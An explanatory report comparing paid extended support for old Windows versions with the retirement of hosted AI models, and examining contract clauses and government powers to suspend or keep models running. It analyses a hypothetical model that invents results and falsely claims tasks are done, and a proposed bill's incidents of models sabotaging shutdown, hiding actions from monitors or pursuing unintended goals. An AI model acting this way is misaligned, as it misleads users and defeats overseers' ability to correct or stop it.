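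Support for business software usually ends in stages. During mainstream support, the maker adds features and fixes faults of every kind. During extended support, it mostly limits itself to security patches, which close holes that attackers could use. Then the free patches stop, but the software keeps running. Microsoft now sells Extended Security Updates (ESU), which provide security patches for up to three years after that. *Licensing Extended Security Updates* (Horwitz, 2020) describes ESU as a way to keep systems secure while customers replace them. The consumer version for Windows 10 includes no new features, non-security fixes or technical help, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*.

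Windows XP came out in 2001, and its normal support ended on 8 April 2014. Microsoft then offered "custom support" under separate contracts. The UK government paid £5.548 million for a year of patches for XP and two other old products, according to Computer Weekly's *Whitehall technology chiefs vetoed new Windows XP support deal*. In a letter dated the day support ended, *Urgent action required for those NHS organisations that have not migrated away* (2014), the Department of Health told National Health Service (NHS) organisations that it would pay for the patches until 14 April 2015 and had no plans to negotiate another national extension. An organisation with more than 250 XP machines also needed its own service agreement with Microsoft, and a new basic one cost £12,500.

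Nobody seems to have had a reliable count of the machines. About 85% of the NHS's 800,000 PCs, or 680,000 machines, still ran XP in September 2013, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *UK government obtains XP support extension* (2014). Yet Silicon UK's *UK Government Agrees £5.5m Deal For One Year’s Additional Windows XP Support* estimated around 200,000 for the whole public sector, by dividing the deal's value at standard prices by a reported charge of about $200 per PC. Large buyers may have paid far less per PC. eWeek reported that the US tax agency paid about $500,000 to cover 58,000 machines, or less than $9 each.

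When the year ended, government buyers had a second deal ready, but the departments' technology chiefs vetoed it to force slower departments to stop using XP. Computer Weekly estimated from the proposed deal's price that up to a third of the government's XP machines were still in use. The Government Technology blog's *Update on the Customer Support Agreement for Windows XP* (2015) described the original agreement as a "one off" and noted that departments had had seven years' warning. Any department that still needed patches could negotiate its own contract.

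### WannaCry and the free patch

On 12 May 2017, attackers began using a program called WannaCry to lock computers and demand payment to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

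Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw in supported versions of Windows that March. Only customers who paid for custom support had received the fix for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003. On the day of the attack, Microsoft made that fix available to everyone, which its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called a "highly unusual step".

Most of the infected NHS devices, however, ran Windows 7 rather than XP. Microsoft still supported Windows 7, but the devices' owners had not installed the March patch. The National Audit Office found that the NHS's technology agency had sent critical alerts in March and April but could not compel local organisations to act, and that the Department of Health had no formal way to check who had complied.

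### Rising prices for Windows 7 and Windows 10

For Windows 7, Microsoft replaced individual negotiation with a price list that doubled every year, and it did the same for Windows 10:

| Version and customer | Normal support ended | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, Enterprise | January 2020 | $25 | $50 | $100 | $175 |
| Windows 7, Pro | January 2020 | $50 | $100 | $200 | $350 |
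| Windows 10, businesses | October 2025 | $61 | $122 | $244 | $427 |
| Windows 10, schools and universities | October 2025 | $1 | $2 | $4 | $7 |

The Windows 7 prices come from TechRadar's *Want to keep using Windows 7 after 2020*, the Windows 10 business prices from Microsoft's *Cost and coverage*, and the education prices from Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm. Customers save nothing by waiting, because those who join late must also pay for the earlier years. A business that first enrolled a Windows 10 PC in November 2026 paid $183, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026).

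Microsoft described the Windows 10 updates as "a temporary bridge", according to TweakTown, but it has already extended them for consumers. It first offered consumers a single year for $30, and in June 2026 it added a second year free, to 12 October 2027. *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) reports that Microsoft announced the extension in an editor's note on an old blog post and a quiet change to a web page. *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* (James, 2026) points out that a memory shortage was pushing up the price of new PCs at the time.

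Around a quarter of the world's PCs still ran Windows 10 at that point, according to an Ars Technica figure repeated in *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2027* (Mitchell, 2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them were enrolled. PCs that weren't enrolled get no patches. Bissett noted that in September 2026 they missed a monthly release of 966 fixes, including two for holes that attackers were already using.

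### What AI companies offer

The closest AI counterpart to paid Windows support with a published price is public extended access on Amazon Bedrock. It applies to models launched before 7 September 2026 whose end dates fall after 1 February 2026. A model enters this stage after at least three months in the legacy period and stays in it for at least three more. During that time, only active users can keep using the model, and its developer sets the price. AWS tells customers to expect to pay more.

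Two models have a published extended price, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From 1 December 2025, customers paid $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list. This was double the launch price of $3 and $15 given in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Customers who could wait for answers could send requests in batches at half the new rate, which equaled the original price. Other models have gone through the same stage without appearing on that list, so their developers may not have raised the price.

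Despite its name, extended access doesn't postpone a model's end date on Bedrock. It is the last part of the notice period, possibly at a higher price. But compared with Anthropic's own schedule, it does come after the end:

| Model | Anthropic's own retirement date | Extended access on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, main regions | 20 April 2026 | 10 June to 10 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 to 8 January 2027 |
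| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 January to 8 April 2027 |

In each case, Anthropic could set a new price for a model it had already stopped offering on its own API. In the smaller regions where Claude 3 Haiku remained available until November, extended access began on the first day of the legacy period, so any price rise could have taken effect without the usual three months' warning.

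This stage will probably disappear as the older models are retired. Barking Iguana's *Surviving a Model Deprecation on Bedrock*, a software developer's guide, points out that AWS describes no such stage for models launched since 7 September 2026.

AWS allows customers to arrange privately with a model's developer to keep using the model after its end date. A bank that wanted to keep an old Claude model would therefore negotiate with Anthropic. Amazon would presumably also have to agree if the model were to stay on its machines. The lifecycle rules set no price or time limit for these arrangements.

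OpenAI makes a similar offer on its own service. Customers may "in some cases" be able to reserve dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask the sales team. In its deprecation policy, OpenAI doesn't list a price, a maximum term or the conditions for qualifying, or specify whether it could end a dedicated deployment early for safety reasons.

Microsoft sells no such extension for base models on Azure, though it sometimes postpones a model's retirement date for all customers, as it did for GPT-4o.

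### Where the comparison fails

A PC running Windows XP keeps working after Microsoft ends support, but it becomes more dangerous to use as attackers find holes that nobody will fix. A model on Bedrock occupies Amazon's hardware for as long as it is available. When Amazon removes it, requests fail for everyone without a private arrangement, including customers who ignored the warnings. The host can also see from its own traffic who is still using the model, whereas in 2015 the UK's Cabinet Office could not estimate how many government PCs still ran XP.

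A Windows customer who buys ESU gets a safer product than one who doesn't, while a Bedrock customer in extended access pays for the same model as before, with the same faults. Bedrock customers usually want the model unchanged because they have built a product around how it behaves. Microsoft similarly promises on Azure that, during a model's normal life, its weights stay fixed and security patches to the software that runs it don't affect its answers. Such patches can stop someone from breaking into the server, but they can't stop the model from giving working help with a cyberattack. The nearest thing to a Windows patch would be a filter that the developer or host puts in front of the model to block dangerous requests, but extended access doesn't require anyone to add one.

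A paid extension makes old Windows machines safer, but it gives attackers more time with a faulty hosted model. If Microsoft refuses to supply patches for an old version of Windows, millions of people may go on using it without them, and an attack like WannaCry can spread from their machines to others. Directions on Microsoft argued in 2024 that giving the Windows 10 patches away would be best for everyone's security. By contrast, if AWS refuses to extend a hosted model, people stop using it on Bedrock.

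The Windows precedent fits better where customers hold their own copies, as with Cohere's downloadable container. These copies keep running after support ends, and the developer could offer a repaired version but could not make anyone install it. The unpatched Windows 7 machines in the NHS suggest that many customers would be slow to install it, even if it were free and they were warned repeatedly.

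### More time for customers, more income for sellers

There is a good case for selling customers more time to migrate from a model with no known safety fault. Barking Iguana gives the example of a team with three products built on one Bedrock model. The team has to run the new model on saved examples, compare the answers, rewrite its prompts, and move traffic gradually, while keeping the old model available in case the new one has problems. A fine-tuned version may also need retraining. A company with dozens of such products, or one whose regulator must approve each change, could easily need more than six months.

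The UK's experience with XP suggests that an extension can work if it has a firm end. If Computer Weekly's estimate is right, the government had retired at least two-thirds of its XP machines by the end of the year of paid support, though it would have retired some anyway. Its technology chiefs evidently thought another year would only reduce the pressure to stop using XP.

The price of extended support puts less pressure on AI customers to migrate than on Windows customers. Microsoft charges for every device and doubles the charge each year, while the extended price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled once and applied only to what the customer used. For a product that sends the model 10 million tokens a day and gets 2 million back, the daily bill would have risen from $60 to $120, adding $5,400 over 90 days. A few weeks of an engineer's time could cost more than that, so a company might reasonably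 pay and put off migrating.

Paid support also gives the seller a reason to keep an old product going. Directions on Microsoft thought that Microsoft "could make some real money" from businesses that stayed on Windows 10. On Bedrock, the developer sets the extended price and is also the company most likely to discover a fault and ask for an early withdrawal, which would presumably reduce its income. The incentive to keep an old model running may be weak while hardware is scarce, because the same machines could run a newer model for more customers. It is probably stronger under a private arrangement or a dedicated capacity contract, where one large customer may pay to reserve the machines even if it rarely uses them.

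When Microsoft faced an emergency in May 2017, it gave everyone a patch that it had been charging for, and no customer lost anything. The seller of an old AI model would instead have to withdraw it from customers who were paying extra because they weren't ready to leave. Outsiders would also be less likely to warn those customers. A researcher who found a fault in a retired model would see that its public shutdown date had passed, but not that companies were still using it under private contracts.

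## Contract rights to suspend a model in an emergency

A company that withdraws a model before its scheduled retirement date may break a promise to customers who are paying for it. Public contracts usually let the company cut off a customer who misuses a model, but they are less clear about what it may do when the problem is the model itself. The contracts between developers and cloud companies probably matter more in an emergency, but they are confidential.

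### Who has a contract with whom

A customer's use of Claude on Amazon Bedrock depends on three contracts. Anthropic supplies the model to Amazon under a private agreement. The customer accepts Amazon's standard terms and, because Anthropic is the seller, Anthropic's end-user terms. Both sets of terms are public, and Anthropic's are in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

A model on a cloud marketplace may be sold by its developer or by the cloud provider. Cohere sells its own models on Bedrock, but Amazon sells DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and customers accept the licence published with each model. Microsoft says that it sells OpenAI's models on Azure, while Anthropic sells Claude through Azure Marketplace. For Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic (2024) published separate terms that made it a direct party to the contract with each customer.

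After a sudden withdrawal, the customer needs to know which company to complain to. AWS requires customers to take any dispute with an outside seller directly to that seller. Cohere accepts no responsibility for the availability of the cloud company's marketplace. So if a Cohere model disappeared from Bedrock without explanation, each company could refer the customer to the other. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

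### What the public clauses allow

| Company and clause | Whom it can affect | Grounds | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, faster retirement on its own API | Everyone using the model | Safety or compliance concerns | No minimum |
| AWS, GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock | Everyone using the model | Same as OpenAI's | Same as OpenAI's |
| Microsoft, emergency retirement | Everyone using the model | Compliance or security issues | "Shortened", with no minimum given |
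| AWS, discontinuing a material part of a service | Everyone using it | None needed with 12 months' notice; for less, an emergency, a risk of harm to AWS or its services, an intellectual property claim, or the law | 12 months, or as much as is practicable |
| AWS, discontinuing Claude Platform on AWS | Everyone using it | None needed | Where practicable |
| AWS, suspension | One customer | Security risk, possible liability, harm to other customers' systems, fraud, breach, non-payment or insolvency | Immediate |
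| Anthropic, suspension | One customer, though some grounds would apply to all | Risk to its services or an attack on them, misuse, legal prohibition, a material rise in costs, or loss of a supplier | Reasonable efforts to notify |
| Anthropic, ending the contract | One customer | None needed | 30 days |
| Cohere, suspension through a cloud company | One customer | Breach or non-payment | 14 days to put it right, or less if the suspected breach threatens irreparable harm or other customers |

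Microsoft applies one lifecycle policy to the models it sells and those its partners sell, so its right to retire a model in an emergency covers both. That seems to include Claude, even though Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry. Microsoft doesn't define a security or compliance issue in the policy, or say whether Microsoft, the developer or a regulator has to find one. It refers customers to the Azure terms of service for details.

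The 12-month promise in the AWS customer agreement probably doesn't protect individual models. The promise covers any "material functionality" of a service, yet AWS routinely retires Bedrock models with much less notice, so it evidently doesn't count a single model as material functionality. On that reading, the emergency exception to the promise is also irrelevant to a single model, and an early withdrawal would depart only from the Bedrock lifecycle policy.

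Google Cloud may also distinguish between a service and a partner's model offered through it. In August 2020, it promised customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinued a service. If it still makes that promise, it can't count each partner's model as a service, because it gave only 32 days' notice for Claude 3 Opus.

### Suspending a customer and suspending a model

Most of the suspension clauses depend on what a customer has done. If a customer used a model to write malware, AWS could suspend that customer immediately, and Cohere could have the cloud company do so. But Cohere's suspension clause would give it no grounds to act if it found that its own model was dangerous even when customers had broken no rule. Under its terms, however, Cohere has no duty to keep a version on a cloud marketplace once that version is older than the two most recent updates.

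Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend a customer's access to all or part of its services, and a single model presumably counts as a part. Some of the grounds for suspension don't depend on the customer's behaviour. If the law prohibited a model, or an attack threatened the systems that run it, Anthropic could suspend every customer at once on the same ground.

Anthropic uses nearly the same wording for customers on Bedrock, where it has no access to the machines. These customers agree that Anthropic may suspend the service, but only Amazon can block their requests. Cohere's terms fit this arrangement better. Cohere reserves the right to "require" the cloud company to suspend a customer, so it presumably has a matching right in its agreements with those companies.

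Anthropic and AWS can also each end their contract with a customer for any reason, with 30 days' notice. This would be a clumsy way to withdraw one model, because a customer who lost its Anthropic contract would lose every Claude model it covered, and a customer who lost its AWS contract would also lose its databases and websites there.

### What customers are owed

Customers can expect very little compensation after a sudden withdrawal. When Anthropic suspends a service under its terms, it accepts no liability for the consequences. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify customers in writing and, if possible, to restore access once it has dealt with the cause.

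If Anthropic withdrew a model in breach of its contract, a customer could claim damages, but only up to the fees it had paid over the previous 12 months. The claim could not include lost profits or the cost of buying a substitute. A company that had spent $20,000 a month on Claude could recover at most $240,000. Cohere's limit for customers on cloud marketplaces is six months' payments or $500, whichever is greater, so a company with the same spending could recover at most $120,000.

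AWS also limits damages to 12 months' payments for the service concerned. If a service is unavailable, AWS accepts liability only for service credits, which reduce the customer's bill. For customers in the European Union, these limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

A customer can request a credit for anything AWS charged while a service was unavailable. Each service's SLA defines "unavailable", so a customer who lost access to one model while the rest of Bedrock kept working might not qualify. If AWS suspended a customer, that customer would get no SLA credits for the suspension period.

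Customers who pay per request should stop paying when the model becomes unavailable. Those who have reserved capacity on Bedrock are worse off, because they can't cancel the reservation and AWS charges them for the full term even if they end their agreement with it. The published terms don't cover the case where AWS withdraws the model partway through. A bank that reserved capacity for six months and lost the model after two would have a good argument for a credit covering the other four, but it would have to claim that credit itself.

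### A model that deceives its users

Suppose a developer's internal tests show that when one of its models can't finish a task, its output sometimes contains made-up results and a claim that the work is done. No law prohibits this, and attackers can't use it to break into anything. The developer wants to stop the model this week.

OpenAI could do so most easily. Its exception for "safety or compliance concerns" should apply, because a model that deceives its users is a safety concern in the ordinary sense. The word "concerns" also suggests that OpenAI doesn't need proof and could act on early test results. AWS could withdraw GPT-6.1 Sol from Bedrock on the same basis.

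Microsoft's wording is narrower because it covers compliance and security but not safety. Invented test results would not normally count as a security problem. They might if the model also hid its actions from the people responsible for a computer system, who then couldn't protect the system properly. Microsoft could instead argue that the model failed to comply with Microsoft's own rules for AI products, if "compliance" includes internal standards as well as the law.

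Anthropic's suspension clause is poorly suited to a model that deceives its users. It covers risks to the services, such as an attack, not risks the services pose to the people who use them. Anthropic might cite higher costs as a ground for suspension if checking the model's answers had become expensive, but that would be a roundabout way to deal with deception.

Anthropic may not need the clause for its own API, because it doesn't promise in its commercial terms to keep any particular model available. It does promise 60 days' notice on its model deprecations page, but it doesn't list that page among the documents that make up the whole agreement, so a customer might be unable to enforce the notice period. A court or arbitrator could decide otherwise, especially if Anthropic had repeated the promise in a signed contract.

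AWS's broadest ground would be the clause that lets it suspend an individual customer whose use of a service could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. An accounting firm that passed the model's invented figures to its clients could face claims from them, so its use of the model would arguably qualify. But to stop the model for everyone this way, AWS would have to apply the clause to thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong, and the clause doesn't seem to have been written for that.

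The exact wording of the contract may not deter a company that wants to withdraw a model. A customer who challenged the withdrawal would have to prove a breach, and would then recover no more than a year's fees. Most customers would also be glad to stop using a model that lied to them. Losing their trust would be a bigger risk to the company than a lawsuit, particularly if it couldn't publish its evidence.

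### Whether the developer can make the cloud company act

The public contracts give a developer no power to order a cloud company to withdraw a faulty model. Anthropic's end-user terms bind Anthropic and the customer, and Amazon is not a party to them. Any such power would have to come from the private agreement between the developer and the cloud company. Without that power, a developer can only ask, as Anthropic asked AWS in June 2026.

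There are some signs of what these agreements contain. Cohere has a right to have a customer suspended, but only for misuse or non-payment. In the lifecycle terms for GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS has publicly accepted OpenAI's safety exception. AWS also warns customers that it may end their agreement immediately if a technology supplier "requires us to change the way we provide the software". AWS evidently expects that some suppliers can impose changes, but the warning covers suppliers of every kind, so it doesn't show that any AI developer can.

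Because the agreements are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a developer may demand a withdrawal, on what grounds, or how quickly the cloud company would have to carry it out. They also can't tell which company would pay to compensate customers, or whether the developer would have to share its evidence. A duty to share evidence could cause delay in the deception case, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, and a developer might hesitate to give a competitor its internal test results.

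Without Amazon's help, Anthropic could forbid Bedrock customers to use a faulty model by changing its end-user terms, which takes 30 days' notice. That would be much faster than a six-month legacy period, but still slow for an emergency. Honest customers would probably comply, and AWS would have a stronger reason to suspend the rest for breaking terms they had accepted. An attacker would ignore the change, so this approach would work better against a model that deceives its users than against one that helps with cyberattacks.

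Anthropic could act even faster by warning customers directly. A customer who learned that a model was inventing results could switch to another the same day. However, Anthropic would need to reach the people who run the affected products. AWS reserves the right to share information about customers' use of a model with the model's developer, but does not promise to.

### When the cloud company wants to stop and the developer objects

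The opposite dispute could arise if Amazon's reviewers noticed the deception first, in Bedrock traffic. Anthropic might reply that the examples were rare, or that the customers had written confusing instructions.

Amazon could still stop the model because it runs the machines. It would face the same weak claims from customers as Anthropic. Anthropic could probably also avoid liability to customers, since its terms allow for a supplier cutting off something Anthropic needs to provide the service. Amazon's main risk would be a claim from Anthropic under their private agreement, for example if Amazon had promised to offer the model for a minimum period.

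Cloud companies have even more freedom over some services that they don't operate. AWS may discontinue Claude Platform on AWS at any time, and needs to give notice only where practicable. On Azure, Microsoft could presumably use its emergency right to remove Claude from Foundry even if Anthropic objected. It may have similar freedom with OpenAI's models, which it licenses separately.

A mistaken withdrawal would also be easier to correct than a mistaken refusal to withdraw. If Amazon stopped a Claude model without good reason, many customers could move to the Claude API during the dispute, and Amazon could later restore the model. But people would keep relying on the model's answers throughout the dispute if Amazon refused to stop a model that was deceiving them.

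## Government orders to withdraw a model or to keep it running

A government can override the contracts between developers, cloud companies and customers. The European Union and the United States each have a power that can take a model off the market, and the US used its power in June 2026. Both powers apply mainly to the developer, so stopping a model on another company's machines may require a second order or that company's cooperation.

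### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can do so whenever it is "necessary and appropriate", but it can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Read literally, the article makes it easier to request a recall than a risk reduction, though EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately.

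The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to deal with the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action. Providers also have the procedural rights of companies under EU product-safety law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These normally include at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases.

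Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

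In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act. A dangerous fault alone would not be enough, although a provider that failed to deal with one might well be breaching its duty to reduce systemic risks.

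These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The EU had by then postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but not these powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. OpenAI will have retired GPT-4.1 by then, but Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o until October 2027.

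The Commission has started cautiously. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quoted the remark but considered a recall unlikely. The Commission also has few people to build a case. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

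### The US export letter of 12 June 2026

The US Commerce Department used export-control law against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first known use of that law to control a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Export controls often apply to items on a public list. The Biden administration had added a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Commerce Department instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to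 restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS presumes it will refuse any application. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

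Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

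Blocking users outside the United States would not have been enough, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not give access to a French engineer in Chicago on a temporary visa, or to some of its own employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

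Commerce may not have had the authority to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a prompt and get an answer, but never receive the weights or source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The cited regulation also concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick restricted access for foreigners from every country. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

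Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another argument, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. A customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question. Anthropic had to comply with the controls before it could dispute them.

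### Shutdown duties in US laws and bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them, so developers would not have had to disable weights that others had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

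The laws that California and New York later passed require developers to disclose information instead. Developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the authorities about serious incidents. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) notes that a company can technically comply with California's law by publishing documents that reveal very little. A regulator might learn from an incident report that a model was dangerous, but these reporting duties don't give it a way to shut the model down.

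The federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July 2026, would add independent audits and override state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock considered it the best framework proposed so far, but found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate. Semafor reported that a separate Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

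The most direct proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Large AI companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off individual users and shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", such as:

- a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model hiding its actions or abilities from a monitoring system
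- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model pursuing goals that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

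The government could use this power only after an incident had happened outside structured testing, which would be too late for many faults. If a developer's own tests showed that a model invented results, the government could not order a shutdown on that basis. It probably could not have used the bill against Fable 5 either, because the concern there was that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards.

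A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if officials showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have a broader power to block models that outside assessors found to present "unacceptable risks".

### Which copies an order would reach

| Power | Developer's own service | Partner-operated cloud service | Copy on a customer's machines |
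|---|---|---|---|
| EU request under Article 93 | Yes, in the EU | Only through the developer | Only through the developer |
| US export letter to the developer | Yes | A separate letter or published rule may be needed to bind the host | Can block new deliveries to foreigners; probably can't disable existing copies |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Only if the developer controls the copy | Only if the developer controls the copy |
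| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes, if the company is large enough | Yes, if the host is large enough | Probably not |

The Commission would send an Article 93 request about Claude to Anthropic, even though only Amazon can stop the model on Bedrock. Anthropic would have to rely on its private agreement with Amazon. The threat of a fine would give Anthropic a strong reason to press Amazon to act, but Amazon would not face that fine.

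It is also uncertain how far a "recall" extends. In the AI Act, a recall includes disabling an AI system already supplied to the organisations that use it, while a "withdrawal" only means keeping a system in the supply chain off the market. The definitions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, are written for AI systems, the products built around models, rather than for models themselves. If the Commission applied them to models anyway, it could ask Cohere to recall a container that a bank had downloaded. Cohere could then ask the bank to delete it, but Article 93 would not require the bank to do so.

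The US export rules are more flexible. BIS can send a letter to one company or publish a notice that applies more widely, so it could bind Amazon and Google as well as Anthropic. Customers may also have duties if they give foreign staff access to a restricted model. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any provider was still routing their requests to the two models through a managed service.

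The AI Kill Switch Act would come closest to covering hosts directly. It would apply to any company that operates a covered model, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Amazon could be covered for a model it runs on Bedrock. A bank running its own copy for its staff would not be covered, and a small host could fall below the revenue threshold while serving the same dangerous model.

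### Orders to keep a model available

Governments also depend on AI models and may want to keep one that its developer wants to withdraw. The main US law for compelling supply is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. Congress must periodically renew the act's main powers.

In February 2026, news outlets reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the act against Anthropic. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about a plan to withdraw it. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any such restrictions. The government does not appear to have issued an order under the act. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which discouraged the use of Claude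 rather than compelling its supply.

The act might apply more readily to a planned withdrawal than to that dispute. Removing Anthropic's restrictions would arguably have meant forcing it to supply a product it did not sell, while an order to keep an old model running would require a developer to continue supplying an existing product. If a military planning system depended on a model due for retirement, the government could presumably make the developer keep it available for that contract. The act also protects companies from damages claims that result from complying with an order, so other customers who lost capacity might have no remedy.

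A safety fault would make such an order much harder to justify. Congress wrote the act with goods such as steel in mind, and it does not seem designed for a supplier who believes its product has become dangerous to the buyer. The government might still decide that losing the model was the greater danger, for instance if it was using the model to defend power stations against an ongoing attack. The developer could then be ordered to keep running the model for one customer after withdrawing it from everyone else.

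The June suspension shows how quickly a government can want a model back. Losing both models had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, for a list of approved organisations. Commerce had assessed the risk of the models being diverted to others, and Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place.

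### Acting quickly and having to prove the danger

The case for fast executive power is that a developer may misjudge how dangerous its model is, or may not want to lose the income from it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and acted only when Anthropic refused. If attackers could use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, even a three-week hearing would be too slow. Some of the evidence may also be secret. If the government is wrong, it can restore the model, as it did after 18 days in June.

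The facts of the June case don't support that argument very well. The report that alarmed the government included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one. Because Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order. Critics in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had. Such orders could make companies reluctant to share evidence of each other's faults, and Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights could also lock out the foreign researchers a developer needs to repair the model.

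Bullock and Rozenshtein both want Congress to replace improvised orders with a legal process. A statute would require the government to meet a known standard and let a company challenge the evidence. These protections matter especially when the government and the company are already in conflict. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when the June letter arrived, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so it was hard to rule out a political motive.

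A strict standard of proof also has risks. A model that invents figures for accountants might never create an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not block it under Anthropic's bill, however much damage it did. With cyberattacks, the government might not be able to prove that a catastrophe was imminent until it was too late to prevent it.

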